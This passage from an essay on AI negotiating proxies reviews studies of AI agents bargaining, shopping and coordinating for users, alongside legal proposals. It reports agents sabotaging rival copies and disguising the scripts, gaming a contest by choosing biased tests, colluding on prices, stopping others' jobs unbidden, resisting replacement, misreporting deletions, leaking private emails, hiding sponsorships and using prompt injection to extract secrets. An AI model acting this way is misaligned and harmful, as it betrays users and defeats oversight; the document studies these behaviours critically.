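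When people in the room put pressure on an interpreter, it mostly benefits those people. Hospital interpreters kept interviews on schedule for the doctors they worked with every day, and dragomans softened messages to officials who could punish them. In both cases the interpreters' choices strengthened the already powerful. Changing who is present can help, and so can letting the weaker side choose or pay the interpreter.

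An intermediary who wants agreement for its own sake tends to press whichever side seems more likely to yield, as Mavrocordatos did when he urged the Ragusans to sell their furniture. People who deal with him repeatedly learn to act stubborn and discount his warnings, so his influence should shrink. He can do more harm to people who deal with him only once and do not know what he wants.

An intermediary's own opinions are the most likely of these causes to turn into power, because he knows what he wants and can wait for a good opportunity. Trist could act on his opinions only once, because Polk read the treaty, knew who was responsible and dismissed him. An official who hides his views, as some federal agencies in American health policy may have done, could act on them for years in smaller matters by choosing which offers to pass on. Banning gifts would not affect such an official. The people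 he serves could learn more by occasionally sending the same offer through someone with different opinions and comparing the answers.

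## What AI proxies have done when bargaining for people

An AI proxy is an AI system that searches, negotiates or agrees terms on a person's or organisation's behalf. Few principals have the means to test one human intermediary against another, but researchers can compare AI proxies more easily by giving one task to several systems, or to many copies of one system. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026.

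These proxies earned nothing from the bargains they made, but some still left their users worse off. A few bargained badly, and others had too little information about the people they served. Others seem to have picked up harmful habits in training, or settled when they should have held out. Fixing one of these faults may not fix another.

### Weaker proxies, worse prices

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a market in second-hand goods for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their proxy should behave. Each proxy had $100 to spend. The proxies then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards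 to hand over the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times at once, with the same people and goods, although only one run counted. In two runs, including the real one, every proxy used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Opus sold the same item for an estimated $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Together, these estimates imply that an item sold for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

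Haiku's users lost roughly an eighth of the average price on each deal, more than three times the largest estimate for Chicago's real estate agents. The money went to the other party. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the difference may reflect skill at finding keen buyers rather than at haggling, but users with Haiku were worse off either way.

The users did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They also saw the results of all four runs before learning which was real. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. An employee took part in only about five deals in the real run, for things as different as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, so a difference of a few dollars on a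 deal was easy to miss.

Some employees had asked for a hard bargainer and others for a friendly one. Sellers who wanted a hard bargainer got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. The instruction itself had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The proxies could follow instructions about style, and one played an exasperated cowboy down on his luck at an employee's request. But an order to be tough probably does not help a weak negotiator judge how high the other side will go.

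The participants were colleagues clearing out their cupboards, and some had told their proxies to be nice. The results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be in negotiations over a salary or a house, where users would check the terms more carefully and the other side might bring professional help. But they show that two proxies from the same company, with the same instructions, can get noticeably different prices.

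### What a short chat leaves out

In a sequel, employees at six Anthropic offices each brought a book and sent a proxy to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) also measured how well the proxies knew their users. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The proxy's ranking agreed with the user's on 61 per cent of pairs of books.

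Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But ten books make 45 pairs, of which a proxy that guessed would get about 22 right, and these got about 27. A proxy that swapped one of the ten for another it thought better would therefore be wrong about four times in ten, however well it negotiated. (Many of the mistakes were probably between books the user liked about equally, which would make them less costly.)

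Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the proxies did not know about their users, and much less because of how they traded. Here the user, not the proxy, had the missing information, and had no quick way to pass it on. In Project Deal, one proxy bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic then repeated each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. But proxies told to be tough and merciless did slightly better, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site ifeng summarised in October 2026.

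Even when a proxy has the information, it may fail to communicate it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four AI agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that should have settled the matter. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. If each agent had been speaking for a different person, the facts known to only one person's agent would usually have failed to change the decision in the groups running the other models.

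### Dearer choices for richer users

More information about a user can also make a proxy's advice worse. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what proxies do once they know how rich their users are. They invented 32 users, all called Alex. Each was either wealthy or in financial trouble, and either a senior professional or an hourly or junior worker. The users also differed in health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 32 covered every combination of these five traits, so each wealthy Alex had a counterpart in financial trouble who was otherwise identical.

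Every Alex made the same requests, for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The proxy searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. Flight prices ranged from $91 to $883 and were the same for everyone, so only the user's personal information could explain any difference between the recommendations for a rich Alex and a poor one. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models and compared the average prices of the five recommended options.

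Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every field where they gave enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. The proxies did not have to read anything about Alex, but most looked up Alex's finances in nearly every trial.

If the request was just "Find me a flight", this may not be a distortion. A rich traveller might well choose the better seat after seeing all 200 flights, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they cannot tell. But the models adjusted more for rich users than for poor ones. Compared with recommendations without any personal information, they recommended flights that cost $85 more on average for rich users and $51 less for poor users. The insurance they recommended cost $172 a month more for the rich and only $14 less for the poor.

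The recommendations Alex got when asking for the cheapest flight are much harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5. The models rarely mentioned considering anything besides cost. The figures are averages of five options, so they do not show which flight Alex would have booked, and a list that began with the cheapest flight could still have a high average. But the poor users' lists show that much cheaper flights were easy to find.

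Alex did better by naming a figure. A $200 limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Priyanshu and colleagues also tested whether privacy controls would help. In some trials the proxy could look up Alex's traits in a profile, and the researchers blocked one trait at a time. In others it had to work from an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait. Rich and poor users had emails with the same subject lines but different contents, so "Your Annual Tax Filing" might show $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. The table gives the dollar gap in flight prices between rich and poor users, averaged over all kinds of request.

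| Model | Full profile | Finances blocked | Job blocked | Any two emails | All ten emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 248 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 17 | 197 | 175 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | −2 | 25 | 13 | 5 |

Blocking Alex's job widened the gap for all five models and raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that hiding a single trait is not enough, because a model can work out a user's wealth from the remaining details.

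Their figures support only part of this. When the finances were blocked, the gap almost disappeared, even though a proxy could still see that Alex was a senior executive in an expensive neighbourhood. So the models either did not infer Alex's wealth from those clues or did not act on it. The notice that access was restricted may have served as a hint. Blocking the job failed because it left the finances visible. The argument is stronger for a real inbox, where money can come up in any message and no single setting can block it.

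Limiting how many emails the proxy could open backfired because the proxy chose which ones to read. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97 per cent of trials. When given the whole inbox, it also read about Alex's health, neighbourhood and other topics, and the gap shrank. When proxies could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap.

Habit is the most likely cause of the gap. The experiment did not reward proxies for making more expensive choices, and no seller took part. Lack of skill does not explain the gap either, since some of the weakest models had the smallest gaps. The study does not trace where the habit came from, but the models may have learned it from text in which rich people fly business class. The habit is avoidable, since GPT-5-nano looked up Alex's finances in 87 per cent of trials but made little use of them.

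Consulting a second proxy might not reveal this pattern. Governor Hunter could check his interpreters against Madame Montour because she did not share their interests. But the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models gave more expensive recommendations to largely the same users, even though rival companies had trained them. A rich user who consulted two of them would probably find their similar answers reassuring. A more useful test would be to give one proxy the same request twice, once with access to the user's personal information and once without.

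The study's users were invented and were either very comfortable or badly off. Most people are somewhere in between, so the gaps between real users would probably be smaller. Each trial also ended with the recommendations, whereas a real user could object to a $600 seat.

Allouah and four co-authors (2025) found that AI shopping proxies often concentrated on a few products and ignored others, and that updating the model could change which products they chose. A seller could therefore lose much of its business overnight without changing its product or price.

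### Settling too easily

Some proxies had the information about what their users needed but did not insist on those needs being met. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each proxy served one person with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one simulation, of a fully booked clinic, a proxy for an urgent patient had to get an appointment before a deadline, which meant moving someone else's routine visit to a new time. Teams running Claude Opus 5 managed this for 70.5 per cent of urgent patients, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator.

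In most of the failures, the Opus 5 proxies booked the patient for a later day instead of changing a routine appointment. Claude Sonnet 5 often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. This benefited people who already had appointments. Opus 5 usually had the information it needed. Even when a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one proxy knew all of them by the end in 80 per cent of the failed cases.

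Paliskara and colleagues then told the proxies to accept no substitute for a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's. Instructions worked here, although they had made little difference in Project Deal. This is probably because these proxies could already do the job and only needed to be told not to give up, whereas instructions don't make a proxy better at judging prices.

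Another simulation gave researchers' proxies a shared computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 proxies that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen proxies instead stopped or cut back other people's jobs without permission between four and seven times a run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but that would not help someone whose job had been stopped.

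According to ifeng, some of the more cooperative proxies in Project Swap took books their users ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This served Anthropic's aim of sending everyone home with a book.

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic tested a sharper conflict by assigning three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in Rust, Go and TypeScript respectively, without telling any copy about the others. Only one version could end up running. Copies of every model soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival versions, sometimes disguising the scripts as another copy's work.

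Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in a lockout or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In many of these truces, the copies sensibly cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which version performed best. In the contest Anthropic describes, the Rust copy looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two copies abandoned their users' instructions.

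Two of the three users would have been disappointed whatever the copies chose. But the copies distorted the choice by picking a winner without anyone asking the users, who might have cared less about performance than about which language their staff could maintain.

Proxies can also make agreements at the expense of people outside them. In the same study, between three and eight proxies acted as rival sellers with identical costs, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny, whereas Kenya's maize traders had to know each other to keep prices up. The proxies served their users well, but customers would have paid more.

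### When both sides know too much

A user has to tell a proxy the most it may pay, but the other side would benefit from knowing that figure. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much proxies knew about each other. It tested ten models, usually with copies of the same model on both sides. In one game, three buyers and three sellers each named one final price. Sometimes they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and sometimes they knew every exact figure.

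With exact figures, the gains from trade fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent for Grok 4.7. Sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers offered less with all but one. Something similar could happen with the horse. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay 100 might ask for 90, and a buyer who knows that the seller would accept 60 might offer 70. Each would accept the other's price, but if neither can speak again, there is no sale and neither side benefits.

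When the proxies could exchange several offers, they agreed more often, but sometimes on very uneven terms. With exact figures and six messages, Grok 4.7 always reached a deal. Its sellers took 98.7 per cent of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. In a game of swapping goods, GPT-5.1 made a counteroffer that raised its own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent and called it "more balanced". The other proxy objected and got better terms.

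Other proxies were too accommodating. In 8.9 per cent of negotiations where Sonnet 5 had no information about the other side's limit, it tried to accept a deal that was worse for its user than no deal. It had its user's limit, so this looks like carelessness or eagerness to agree. It never did this when it also had the other side's limit, perhaps because having both figures made a bad offer more obvious.

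Exact information, though sometimes harmful, helped nine of the ten models when the proxies had ten kinds of goods to swap, because it let them find exchanges they would otherwise have missed. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum. The researchers gave all these proxies precise values, but few real users could put an exact figure on everything they want, so a proxy would often have to guess.

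A proxy may also try to trick the other side into revealing private information. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI proxies over matters such as jobs and leases. In one of them, according to ifeng, a proxy tried to get confidential information from its opponent through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to another AI system into a message. If this works, the other side may learn a limit that a user told their proxy in confidence.

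Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator whose only aim was to maximize the combined gains. Its proposals still needed both sides' agreement. It came close to the best possible result, in markets where proxies bargaining directly had done better with less information. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, while real users would have a reason to exaggerate, as the horse's buyer and seller did. Users would also have to trust whoever ran the mediator to keep their limits secret.

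## Whose interests an AI proxy carries

Users might find it easier to trust an AI mediator with their limits than a human one. Human intermediaries had families to support, land to buy and old age to provide for, and an AI proxy has none of these needs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents get no satisfaction from money and that their makers can copy them at almost no cost. The economists expect such agents to have less power than human ones to charge for their work.

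AI proxies may differ in kind from every earlier intermediary, because a principal who distrusts one can replace it in minutes and a computer can log every message the proxy sends. If that is enough to keep a proxy from gaining power over its principal, the bans on gifts and private meetings that governments wrote for interpreters would be unnecessary for AI proxies.

### Replacing a proxy and reading its logs

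The claim about needs seems right for the software itself. Boubou Penda took cattle and gold because he could keep them, and a copy of a model has no use for either. But replacing a model is harder than it looks, because a new copy has the same habits as the old one, whereas a French commandant who dismissed his interpreter got a man with different friends and habits. If one company's model serves most people, a second opinion will often come from the same model as the first.

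Kapoor and colleagues expect a proxy to learn about its user over years of conversations, so a user who moved to a rival company would get much worse service. Interpreters in French West Africa became similarly hard to replace because they remembered what each new commandant did not know. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to ensure that users can take their data with them when they leave. That would help, although what a model has learned about someone's tastes may be harder to move than a list of past purchases.

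Logging every message an AI proxy sends and receives could be an advance. With a complete log of Macartney's embassy, historians would not have had to guess about the emperor's seventh refusal for two hundred years. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it, and a user who checks every message saves little time by having a proxy. The company that runs the proxy also usually keeps the log, much as Sir William Johnson's son-in-law kept the minutes at Fort Stanwix.

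Engineers design today's agent logs for finding bugs, according to Cheong, Hua and colleagues in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, so the logs may not show which company's instructions shaped a decision. The reasons a model writes down can also leave out what influenced it. In one case that Cheong and colleagues describe, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names, but it had only removed them from one file and still had them in the current session. And if a proxy never asked a cheaper seller for a price, the log will not contain that price.

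### The company behind the proxy

The main reply to the argument that an AI proxy has no stake of its own is that the company behind it does. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests a proxy may serve while it appears to work only for its user. Shadow principals can influence the proxy through its training, its hidden instructions or the information it receives. The user sees none of this and believes that he alone controls the proxy, so he has no reason to correct it. Stocker and Lehr add that a proxy earns more trust by serving its user well, which makes the user more vulnerable if it later stops doing so.

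*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a phonograph for under $450. The proxy buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. The user has overpaid by $50 but probably thinks he has saved $100. The proxy's company may have earned a commission from the more expensive shop. Or the proxy may have chosen that shop because the shop campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values in the proxy's training. The user loses $50 either way, but a ban on commissions would prevent the loss only in the first case.

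Desai and Riedl also examine the rules that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published for its models in February 2025. A model was to obey the platform first, then the developer who built a product with it, and then the user. This order lets a company stop users from doing harm, but it also lets a shop tell its assistant to steer customers away from a competitor. The rules included an example of this as correct behavior. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an assistant would legally be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

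Models do follow such commercial instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Models even promoted payday loans when given hidden instructions to do so.

Kapoor and colleagues contrast "platform agents", which companies control and design to serve their own business, with "agent advocates", which answer only to their users. An advocate might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Shahidi and colleagues similarly distinguish "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a marketplace lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent may steer its user, but it can also do the job better because the marketplace gives it data and tools that outsiders lack.

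A user could therefore sensibly choose the less loyal proxy. In Anthropic's office market, being represented by the weaker model cost users roughly an eighth of the average price. If a platform's proxy bargained as well as the stronger model but quietly took 3 per cent for its company, its user would still do better than with a loyal proxy that bargained only as well as the weaker model. Foreign firms in China kept their compradors for much the same reason.

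### Commissions and advertising in 2026

OpenAI added purchases to ChatGPT in September 2025. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes ChatGPT as "the user's AI agent" and says that merchants pay a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI says the fee does not influence which products ChatGPT shows. But when several merchants sell the same product, their ranking depends partly on whether they have enabled Instant Checkout, the feature that carries the fee. OpenAI says it does this to make shopping easier for users, but it also gives merchants a reason to sign up and pay. *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a 4 per cent charge from late January 2026 for Shopify merchants who opted in.

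Advertising in ChatGPT followed early in 2026. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, ads appeared in 89 countries, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In September OpenAI also opened the system to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). A language model works out what the user wants from several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ads, according to Osmundson (2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

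OpenAI has promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it will always label ads, as Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* notes. These reports contain no evidence that it has broken the promise. The fees and the ads are public, unlike the margin that Swire's comprador took on sugar. But OpenAI now earns money from what its users buy, and a user has no easy way to check whether that affects the advice.

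Other companies have similar interests. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20 per cent commission. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which also draws on a customer's full shopping history. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) write that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own or its advertisers' products against the alternatives. The brief establishes a motive for steering customers but does not measure any steering.

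### One company on both sides

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. One company's product then contains both the assistant that helps the user choose and the agent that speaks for the seller. How this affects the user depends largely on whether the seller's agent can find out what the user has told the assistant.

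Human go-betweens also served both sides, but each could handle only one negotiation at a time. A company whose model represented most buyers and most sellers would handle millions a day. In the sale of a horse, it could know that the owner would take 60 and the buyer would pay 100. It might suggest 80 and save them both an afternoon of haggling. But it might instead suggest 82 to every such pair, favoring sellers because they pay it fees and buyers do not.

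This would be even harder for buyers to detect than a loss of a few per cent is for house sellers. By the same arithmetic, a buyer who overpays by 1 per cent each time would need about 400 purchases to be reasonably sure of it. The company could measure the overpayment from a single day's logs. On a billion purchases of $100, it would total $1 billion. An outside auditor with access to the logs could measure it too, which is the best reason to keep them.

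Cheong and colleagues explain that American agency law lets an agent serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. A user who clicks "agree" without knowing how the company divides its loyalty has hardly given informed consent.

Using the same model on both sides could also make bargains fairer, since neither side would be at a disadvantage because of a weaker proxy. But a company might sell extra computing power to whichever side paid for it. Users could also order their proxies to be stubborn, as Schelling's buyer in effect did with his servant. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that people may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human's. If both sides choose stubborn proxies, many worthwhile bargains will fail.

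### Goals of the model's own

A model might also pursue something that neither its user nor its company wants. Rauba and colleagues argue that this already happens, citing simulated tests in which models from several developers acted against their principals after learning that they faced replacement. A model that behaved this way in real work would have a stake in keeping its job. The ease of replacing it, which is supposed to make a proxy safe, would then give it a reason to deceive.

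Hadfield and Koh cite contrary research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences at all. An unstable preference can still spoil a bargain, but it is less likely to push thousands of bargains in the same direction. Both findings concern models that are now at least a year old, and simulations built around a threat to the model may be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary shopping. Companies' commercial interests are much better documented than any interests of the models.

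### A legal duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to make companies that develop or run AI agents for consumers act in their users' interests, as lawyers must for their clients. The duty would start in fields such as health care and finance and apply only to the task the user has delegated. It would have four parts:

- Companies would disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
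- They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users.
- They would need consent to use what the agent learns for anything beyond the user's instructions, including advertising and training.
- They would need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The brief argues that disclosure alone would not be enough, because users cannot see which options the agent rejected. Private lawsuits would not be enough either, since a user who loses $50 on a phonograph probably will not notice, and would be unlikely to sue if he did. The brief therefore also calls for companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner drafted in June 2026, would require providers to register with the commission and forbid agents from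 benefiting providers at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

Desai and Riedl also want to hold companies responsible, but they warn against treating software as a human agent. Air Canada tried to escape liability for a wrong answer by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to guide how models are trained. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Desai and Riedl would also train them to be loyal and to disclose when they are acting for someone. The agent that paid $350 helped the user by finding what he wanted within his budget, but it was not loyal to him.

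Cheong and colleagues doubt that present agents can meet such standards. The law keeps human agents loyal partly by threatening their money, reputation and freedom, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. It can also fail its user without any motive. In one test, agents disclosed 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts and medical records after a stranger claimed a request was urgent. Complete loyalty to the user could also be dangerous, because the agent would have to ignore its maker's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to.

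The Stanford proposal could still deter harm because it puts the duty on companies, which can lose money. Proving fault is harder, because one company may train the model, another run it and a third write the instructions, and each can blame the others. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the law could presume fault where a company controls the evidence, or make companies pay for some kinds of harm without proof of fault. That would suit the case of the leaked emails better than a duty of loyalty, because nobody was disloyal.

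### Training a model to be loyal

In *Loyal Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether training can make a model more loyal. They defined loyalty as the ability to withhold information that the other side could exploit and to make the right decision when someone plants misleading information. Their 10,298 examples ranged from bargaining over rent to financial advice.

The training for secrecy used a second model, which read each reply and tried to infer the user's private facts without having seen them. The model in training earned up to one point for advancing the user's task and lost up to half a point, in proportion to how much it leaked. For example, it might have to hide the most a tenant would pay in rent, with a weight of 3, and the date she has to move, with a weight of 2. A fully useful reply that reveals only the date leaks two-fifths of the total and scores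 0.8. A reply that reveals nothing but is only two-thirds as useful scores 0.67. The model can therefore score higher by leaking a fact if the reply is more useful as a result.

The table gives percentages, before and after training for the three small models and without any special training for the two commercial ones.

| Model | Private information leaked | Usefulness for the task | Right decision despite planted information |
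|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 → 19 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 → 6 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 71 |
| Marin-8B | 57 → 13 | 51 → 62 | 52 → 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 65 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 66 | 88 |

Telling a model to be loyal worked much less reliably, cutting Llama's leaks by about half but hardly changing Marin's. Training Qwen in mathematics did not reliably make it more loyal either, so better reasoning does not seem to increase loyalty. The trained models rarely kept secrets by lying. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 per cent of their replies and were about as common before training.

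When Huang and colleagues tested two of the models against an opponent not used in training, the models kept most of their improvement in secrecy. The trained models still made the wrong decision between a fifth and a third of the time. The most common leak was a fact nobody had asked for, which the model added to support a reasonable request.

These results are encouraging for a tenant whose landlord is trying to learn her budget. They do not help much with shadow principals, because the opponent in these tests is always an outsider. A company could use the same method to train a model to protect the company's secrets from the user.

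### Cheap representation for people who never had it

Optimists compare AI proxies with what most people have now, usually no representative. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that proxies could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly the wealthy get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. A proxy could compare prices, contest an unfair charge, manage subscriptions, or find other users with the same complaint and help them act together.

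Existing intermediaries would have to compete with AI proxies. Shahidi and colleagues expect proxies to catch on early in markets such as housing, where customers who buy once a decade deal with professionals who trade every day. A proxy on a flat fee would not have a house agent's reasons to hurry a client, because waiting for a better offer would take only a little computing. But a proxy whose company earns 4 per cent of each completed sale would have much the same incentive to hurry as the house agent.

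Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, also give reasons for caution. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it did not. Sellers may respond to proxies by making their prices harder to compare. If everyone's proxy sends out hundreds of job applications, employers will struggle to find the right candidate. Stocker and Lehr worry about an arms race that the people with the best proxies would win.

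Platforms can also keep users' proxies out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction. According to Pattison and colleagues, the case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user. Such a rule would let a marketplace turn away any proxy that found its customers a better price elsewhere. Websites have some legitimate reasons for blocking automated visitors, which can overload them or copy their content. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms restrict agents only as far as necessary to prevent a specific harm.
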